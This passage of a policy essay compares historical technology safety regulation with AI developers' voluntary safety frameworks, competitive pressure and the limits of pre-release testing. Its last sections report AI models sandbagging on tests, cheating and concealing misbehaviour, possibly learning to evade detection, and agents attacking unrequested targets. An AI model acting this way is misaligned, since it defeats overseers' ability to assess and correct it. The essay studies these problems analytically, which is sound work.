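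The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed the following March, killing 157. Both times, a faulty sensor reading triggered the software. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

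JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures and a culture of concealment among the causes the committee identified. The committee's own summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but both parties supported the reform Congress passed that December. The law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those employees' work.

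The same law, which Congress passed because of crashes of Boeing aircraft, barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-warning system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and its chief executive had suggested that it might cancel the larger one, which competes with a popular Airbus model. Congress waived the deadline for both versions, so it was not a binding condition, although Congress required some safety improvements in return.

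Airliners show that a strict safety condition can coexist with fierce competition for decades. Commercial flying became far safer under type certification, while Airbus and Boeing both grew rich. The 737 MAX passed every formal requirement for release, but competition had affected the evidence behind the approval, including which plane Boeing chose to build, how it classified a failure and what it told the FAA. Delegating safety assessment to AI developers would carry the same risk, and the competitive pressure might be greater, since a new model can lose its lead within months.

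### Nuclear power

Nuclear power never had an unregulated period. After the Second World War the US government owned all reactors and nuclear fuel, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build power plants only if they had a licence. The government wanted companies to invest in nuclear power and to show the world that America led in peaceful uses of the atom. It was not responding to an accident. The Soviet Union had connected a small reactor to its electricity grid two months before President Eisenhower signed the Act.

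Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both licensing and promoting reactors. Companies did not object much to needing a licence, because they were asking for access to a government monopoly. They feared liability, since an accident could bankrupt any of them and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. In 1957 Congress capped the total liability for an accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. This removed much of the financial reason for caution, and Congress relied on licensing instead.

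The AEC's two roles soon came into conflict over a proposed reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the commission's panel of safety experts advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. At the time, some members of Congress were complaining that Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead in nuclear power. The AEC tried to keep the panel's report confidential and allowed construction to start.

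Labour unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission. The AEC required one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and the majority held that the full proof of safety could wait until the second. Two justices dissented, arguing that officials would find it hard to refuse the second permit once the company had spent millions on construction. The AEC granted that permit. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. An AI regulator that examined a model only just before release would face similar pressure, because the developer would already have paid for training.

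By the early 1970s, critics included some of the AEC's researchers, who said their superiors had played down doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress divided the agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and another body, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The licensing system had gone 20 years without an independent enforcer. The energy crisis of 1973 helped bring about the split, because supporters of nuclear power also wanted an agency that could concentrate on developing energy.

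The NRC was stricter and slower. Companies ordered few new reactors after the mid-1970s, and a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to further requirements. Critics blame the NRC for the industry's decline, but demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, interest rates rose, and builders made expensive mistakes. Two reactors in Georgia, licensed in 2012, did not enter service until 2023 and 2024, at a total cost of about $35 billion, and construction caused most of the delay. Review can still be very slow. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the NRC completed the formal certification in January 2023.

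Rivalry between states is again an argument for loosening the rules. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the assumption behind its radiation limits that even the smallest dose adds some risk. The order cited energy security and competition with other countries, and required the NRC to weigh the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. A companion order set up a programme for testing new reactors under Department of Energy authority instead of an NRC licence. In June Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner.

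The main order gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and until 23 November 2026 to complete them. Reactors still need licences, because the 1954 Act requires them and a president cannot repeal it. The FDA's experience with review fees suggests that a shorter deadline need not lower the standard if the agency has enough staff and can still refuse applications. The changes to the radiation limits and the use of the Department of Energy affect safety more directly. In that department's programme, the body that wants new reactors built is again the one that decides whether they are safe enough to run.

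### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. Nobody had been harmed and the risk was unknown, but in a letter published in July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses.

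Researchers observed the moratorium, although no law required them to. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace it. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. They wanted riskier experiments done in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and they advised against some experiments altogether. Some of the scientists, including Nobel Prize winners James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, feared that tentative advice would turn into rigid rules. Critics outside the meeting objected that the people who wanted to do the research were deciding how dangerous it was.

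The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biomedical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its funding, which few could do without. The NIH could also penalize researchers for work they did abroad. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with altered DNA in Italy and Israel without the approval he needed at home, and the NIH withdrew some of his grants.

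The guidelines did not bind private companies, which had no grants to lose. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to everyone, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. The NIH invited companies to register their work voluntarily, and most large ones said they followed the guidelines. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier work at Harvard for several months and then, in 1977, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including company laboratories.

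A race to make human insulin in bacteria showed how a gap in safety rules could affect competition. A Harvard team had to use human DNA under the strictest level of containment. It could not find a suitable laboratory at home, so in 1978 it took its materials to a former germ-warfare facility in England. The start-up Genentech and its academic partners built the insulin gene from chemicals instead. The restrictions on human DNA did not apply to synthetic genes, and Genentech's team won. Its method was arguably safer as well as faster, so the rules may have pushed researchers towards a less risky technique, though nobody had designed the exemption for that purpose.

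The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions or were exempt. Competition contributed, since American researchers complained of falling behind companies and foreign laboratories. But the NIH also had new evidence that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory. When government scientists put a mouse virus's DNA into bacteria, the DNA infected mice far less readily than the virus itself. A binding condition can allow a regulator to relax a standard because of evidence like this. In 1982 the NIH's advisers rejected a proposal to make the guidelines entirely voluntary.

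Asilomar shows that researchers can accept restraint before a disaster, and the guidelines came only two years after the letter. But the circumstances were unusually helpful. The researchers were few and knew one another, almost all depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell; Genentech was founded only two months before the guidelines came out. The leading AI developers are private companies that have paying customers and don't need research grants, so the NIH's method of enforcement would have little effect on them.

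### What the four cases leave out

| | Steamboats | Aircraft | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the rule | Fatal boiler explosions | Fear of accidents and demand from industry | Opening of a government monopoly | Scientists' concern before any known harm |
| Who resisted, and why | Many owners and defenders of property rights | Politicians who disagreed about federal and military control | Companies that feared liability more than licensing | Scientists who feared rigid laws |
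| Who enforced it | Federal inspectors and customs officers | Department of Commerce, later the FAA | AEC, then the NRC | NIH, through grants |
| How long it took | 28 years from the first bill to an effective law | About 7 years | Licensing from the start; 20 years to an independent regulator | 2 years |
| Effect of competition | Owners took risks despite inspection | It distorted Boeing's evidence and led to a waiver | It weakened early licensing and helped to prompt the 2025 order | It added to pressure for relaxation, which evidence also supported |

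Deaths were neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule in these cases. Genetic engineers acted before anyone had been hurt, while Congress allowed deadly steamboat explosions to continue for decades. It is therefore hard to predict whether an incident that killed nobody, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, will lead to binding rules for AI.

The table also cannot show how likely such rules are, because all four technologies ended up with them. Historians write more about hazards that led to reform than about those that did not. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* covers a hazard that went without reform for a long time. Britain had rules for boilers on passenger ships and trains by the 1850s, but none for the boilers in its factories, hotels and workshops. Explosions of these land boilers killed 486 people in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s.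 One explosion brought a factory down on a school playground, killing eight children.

Part of the reason was that the industry had organised its own inspections. In 1855 manufacturers in Manchester set up an association whose inspectors examined members' boilers, and its founder said he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association's inspectors had a good safety record, but joining was voluntary. By 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers, and probably the better-kept ones. If a boiler failed inspection, an insurer could refuse to renew the policy, but the owner could keep using it, and some did, with disastrous results.

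Parliament considered compulsory inspection several times. A committee of MPs rejected it in 1871, partly because it feared that owners would take less care if the government took responsibility for safety. Its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. The law Parliament finally passed in 1882 required only that officials be told of explosions and be able to investigate them. Bartrip concludes that private inspection almost certainly delayed government action, and that it never brought explosions under control because it was voluntary.

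Yet deaths began to fall around 1870, before the law and while the number of boilers was still growing rapidly. Makers were switching from wrought iron to stronger steel, and Bartrip thinks that better management, medical care and private inspection may also have helped. A sample that includes only regulated technologies therefore leaves out both hazards that kept killing people because no rule was passed and hazards that shrank without one. A fairer test would start with a list of dangerous technologies drawn up before anyone knew which ones governments would regulate. No such list exists for the technologies that people most often compare with AI.

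## How AI developers have behaved under competition

AI developers are in much the same position as Manchester's boiler owners, who set up their own inspections and kept the power to ignore the results. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A framework is a voluntary condition, because the company writes it, decides whether it has complied and can change it. The companies' conduct under these policies is the most direct evidence of whether developers left to regulate themselves will check too little, and the hardest test is how they act when a rival is ahead.

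### What the frameworks allow when a rival releases first

The clearest clause about rivals is in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development too. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's top managers make the decision. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised that it would first:

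- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Suppose Alder's filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with pathogens, and Birch launches a model whose filter blocks only 50 per cent. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Alder could weaken its filter to 60 per cent and still be more protective than Birch. It could also argue that the change adds little risk, since anyone it refuses can go to Birch. If Cedar then launches a model with no filter, Alder can repeat the argument. The least careful developer would end up setting the standard for everyone. Alder would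 have to announce each step publicly, but the clause would still let it waive its safety requirements when a rival is ahead, which a binding condition does not allow.

The other companies' policies deal with rivals less directly. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 warned that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's framework, published the same month, focused on models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta could argue that its model was no longer unique once a rival had released one with the same abilities. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical thresholds in August 2025, including a requirement that its model answer fewer than one in 20 requests on restricted subjects such as biological weapons. These thresholds do not change when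 a competitor releases a model, but xAI chose both the thresholds and the tests.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original policy set out capability levels, the safeguards each level required and a commitment to pause. PC Gamer quotes the policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. By the spring of 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

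On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the policy's security standard for its next level of safeguards, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and few employees were in a position to steal the model. This reason may well be sound, but an outside authority would have asked for it before the deadline and could have rejected it.

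On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitment to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if one stopped to add safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive had told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

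In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

Anthropic's reasoning fits the worked game, in which Alder gains nothing by testing if Birch is certain to rush. However, every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can reason the same way, and most of them probably do. Anthropic's promise to pause was useful mainly for the time when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew it when that time began to look close.

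The current version, in force since 8 July 2026, replaces the pledge with commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. This is how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* treats each situation:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
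| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
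| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause whenever it would improve safety |

The commitment to delay while in the lead resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. The promise to match careful competitors suits an assurance game. The policy contains no firm promise for the case that most worries supporters of a safety condition, when a careless rival is level or ahead.

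If Anthropic's managers justify going ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, they must publish a comparison with those competitors and describe what they have done to encourage regulation, which makes that justification more awkward. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, must both approve the decision, but neither is an outside authority.

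Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy just before its planned share sale. In an amended filing for that sale, dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. The commitment to delay while in the lead probably still did not apply, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and Amodei had written in September that AI was starting to build better AI across the industry.

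### Shorter tests and late reports

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

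OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Its framework from the same month describes automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and slower examinations by experts. The number of days spent testing is therefore a poor measure of care on its own, since a thousand automated tests can run overnight. More frequent testing isn't always more careful either. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because staff on the shorter schedule had been pushed towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that someone has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester described capabilities that took time to find.

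Late safety reports are easier to verify, because the publication dates are public:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. It regarded the earlier release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. The next day it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release".
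- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a report on 20 August.

In each case, users had the model before outsiders could read the developer's evidence that it was safe, though the developer may have tested it before release. OpenAI's decision about GPT-4.1 also shows what happens when a company can decide for itself which models count as frontier models.

The Future of Life Institute tries to compare developers more systematically in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey responses. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. For the second edition in a row, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent extreme risks from future systems.

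The grades are useful for spotting large gaps, such as the one between the top three and the rest, but they are much less reliable for ranking Anthropic against OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Reviewers can grade only what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer would score worse than one with good documents and poor practice. The indicators and their weights reflect the judgement of an institute that campaigns for strict regulation. The grades can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic got the top score less than three months before it dropped its pledge to pause.

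According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its team assessing catastrophic risks in July, but OpenAI insisted that the team remained. Under a voluntary framework, outsiders have no right to inspect the company to find out which account is true.

### The money behind the pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that they have to keep offering better models to justify those prices. If a three-month delay reduced the value of a $2 trillion company by 2 per cent, its shareholders would lose $40 billion. That is four times the whole prize in the worked game, and a fine would have to be correspondingly large to change the company's decision.

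Capital spending adds to the pressure. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. They spend most of this before they know what their models will earn. While a finished model waits for a safety test, chips keep losing value and lenders still expect interest.

Business customers can also switch to a competing model, often with modest changes to their software. Mills mentions the threat from open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run and which some customers consider safer. A developer that adds filters, refuses more requests or launches late gives its customers a reason to try one.

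Safety measures use computing power that a company could otherwise sell. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring of its models after the break-in at Hugging Face, and that this requires about 20 per cent extra computing. A rival without such monitoring could do roughly a fifth more work with the same chips.

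Financial pressure sometimes encourages caution. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose serious risks to investors, who can sue if it misleads them. But this pressure, like that from cautious customers, gives the company little reason to reduce a small chance of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

### When companies have held back

The best-known case of restraint is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to sell generally because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales of its most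 capable model.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic was therefore responding to a real danger, and the delay also gave defenders time to prepare.

Withholding the model from general sale also had commercial advantages. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its power. The selected organisations became early users, and Anthropic avoided the blame it would have faced if criminals had used the model to attack a hospital. Waiting was also unusually easy because the model was so far ahead of the trend. A company that cared only about profit might have done much the same, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if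 Birch had already launched an equally capable model.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra, a model it was about to launch, was its first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under the framework, OpenAI needed stronger safeguards for Astra during development as well as at release.

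According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has also said that it paused both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position. If true, this is better evidence than the Mythos case, because OpenAI was probably not in the lead. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, judged in September that Anthropic was beating OpenAI. But the claim that the pause hurt OpenAI's position comes from OpenAI itself, and the company had just suffered an embarrassing security failure. Securing its systems before running more powerful agents on them was in its own interest.

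Anthropic went further at the end of November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its policy did not clearly require this. The pause covers only general release, so Anthropic can still use new models internally, including to build better ones, and it can end the pause at any time. Its policy page, updated two days later, still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

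These cases show that developers sometimes accept delay and expense without a law, but not that a safety condition would hold when it matters most. A rule changes a company's behavior only when the company would gain by breaking it, and that is when voluntary restraint is rarest. The cases above don't include the most informative kind, in which a developer that is behind finishes a model, finds that it fails the developer's own test, and keeps it off the market for months while a rival takes its customers.

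Restraint that serves a company's interests can still help establish a rule, as it did with drug makers and steamboat owners, but the company may then shape the rule in its own favor. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. A rule that open-weight developers could not meet would remove that competition.

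### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way for AI companies to slow down together, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a large group of agents could act together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

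Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He believes that current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

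His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
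3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of them. Evaluators inside the company address two problems that a condition on release leaves open, because they can see models in internal use and can tell rivals whether the company is keeping its word without publishing its secrets. Embedding evaluators does not by itself slow development, and its value depends on how independent the evaluators are.

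Coordination among companies needs government help. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms are "legally challenging". American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If Alder and Birch agreed to use the same test for biological risks, they could probably defend the agreement as a technical standard. But an agreement that neither would release a better model before July would limit what customers could buy, much as a cartel does. Companies could make that kind of agreement without legal risk only if the government exempted them from antitrust law or imposed the limit itself. Governments would have to handle global coordination from the start.

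*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption would let the market leaders meet, share information and decide how quickly to release new products. That could preserve their positions whether or not it made anyone safer. A limit set by a public authority would carry less of this risk, because the companies would not choose it.

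Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. A leader has an interest in a slowdown that keeps everyone in their current positions. But Altman and Musk, whose companies had less to gain from this, also responded favourably. Like the executives in Fudenberg and Koh's account, they could express support without committing to anything.

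OpenAI later made a similar proposal, under which developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each limit. OpenAI did not say exactly where the first limit should be or how developers would show that their safeguards were adequate. At the end of September it had joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in a voluntary White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as part of a self-regulatory approach. It covers more companies than Anthropic's own pledge, but gives nobody the power to stop a release.

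*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and outlines principles for legislation. It also defends the company's strategy of leading by example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for competition to improve safety, but the evidence is his own experience. The approach also works best for practices that companies would rather adopt than lose good recruits. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

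### The statement against Anthropic and the resignations

On 18 November 2026, between Amodei's two essays, a public statement described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

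A long list of signatures is weak evidence about how safe a company is, since few of the signatories can have seen inside it. The charge of inconsistency is better supported, because Anthropic had announced that it expected its models to speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic answers that a careful company at the front can influence the others, and that if it were absent, less careful companies would lead the field. The statement's supporters can reply that Anthropic's success also makes the others hurry. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger. News of Anthropic's pause on general releases appeared twelve days after the statement. The criticism may have contributed to the pause, but the timing alone does not prove it.

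Some of the strongest criticism came from staff. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, and he called the company's culture "broken". His criticism carries particular weight because outsiders depend on those reports to judge OpenAI's models. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, stayed. He considered current models low-risk, although he put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

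Employees have some power to enforce a voluntary condition. They know when a company breaks its promises, and the best researchers are hard to replace. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on where they prefer to work, and a wave of resignations would put the same pressure on his own company. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. If they did, the companies would lose skilled people but would also have fewer employees willing to object from inside. Employees' influence may not last. Anthropic's policy is meant to detect, among other dangers, a model that could replace its entire research staff, and a company with such a model would have much less to fear from resignations.

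## Whether safety can be tested well enough to be a condition

A binding condition needs a test that dangerous models fail and safe ones pass. Few results are as clear as the one in Alder's test with volunteers. An authority that blocked a launch would have to defend its reading of the evidence against a company with billions of dollars at stake.

### What developers test

Developers test a model for dangerous capabilities, try to break its safeguards, and study how it tends to behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the company's own tests in all three areas.

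A capability test gives the model tasks that an attacker would want done, such as planning a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice network. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. Such a result shows that testers could not get the model to do the harder tasks with the tools and time they had. Someone with better tools might succeed. Bengio and colleagues add that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse in tests than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can also run out of hard tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities.

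To test safeguards, a red team acts as an attacker and tries to make the model do things it should refuse. Anthropic found no critical weakness of this kind in Opus 5.5, though it temporarily made the cybersecurity filters stricter as a precaution. A pass shows only that these attackers failed in the time they had. Bengio and colleagues report that results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds it runs and what tools it has. Even 3,000 failed attempts can rule out only a success rate above about one in 1,000. At that rate, about 1,000 of a million attempts by the public would succeed, and people who find a method that works tell others.

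Testers measure a model's tendencies by placing it in invented situations where it could deceive its user, sabotage its work or take access that nobody gave it, and counting how often it does so. Good results are weaker evidence of how the model will behave in situations it takes to be real. Even an improvement can be hard to interpret. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it learned of cheating and concealed misbehaviour, and was somewhat reassured that people had noticed them. It wrote that a later model with far fewer such faults could worry it more, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

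### A pass mark and a safety case

An authority could set a pass mark for each test, or it could ask the developer for a safety case. Bengio and colleagues define a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

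Suppose that, to pass, Alder's model needs a filter that blocks at least 99 per cent of a fixed set of 2,000 dangerous requests. Its filter blocks 1,984, or 99.2 per cent, so the model passes. The authority can check this in an afternoon and hold Birch to the same standard.

A safety case for the same model might claim that offering it through Alder's own app will not meaningfully help a novice to produce a pathogen. Alder would have to support each step of the argument:

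1. The filter stops almost all dangerous requests.
2. A user who keeps trying loses the account after five blocked requests.
3. A banned user cannot easily open another account.
4. Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filter.

A reviewer can now see that the pass mark does not account for repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 0.8 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 200 times has about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The ban reduces that to about 4 per cent for one account, but someone with 40 accounts again has about an 80 per cent chance. Alder's case therefore depends heavily on its identity checks, which the fixed set of requests does not test. The case also applies only to the app. If Alder published the weights, the first three steps would no longer protect anyone.

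The disadvantage of a safety case is that it takes skill and judgement to review. The developer writes the argument, and a weak assumption in it can go unnoticed, as Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions did. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate the developer's decision before release.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. In a public review, METR found that a staff survey Anthropic used as evidence had too small a sample and imprecise questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests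 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A rule requiring an adequate safety case before release might therefore have held back a model that METR later judged low-risk, at least in this respect.

### How reliable the results are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote or advised on, concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. It describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and behaviour in the world. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, good scores do not reliably predict what happens in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. In one study, models that researchers had trained to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, though their benchmark scores were similar. Engineers in older safety-critical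 industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but AI researchers cannot yet give a robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

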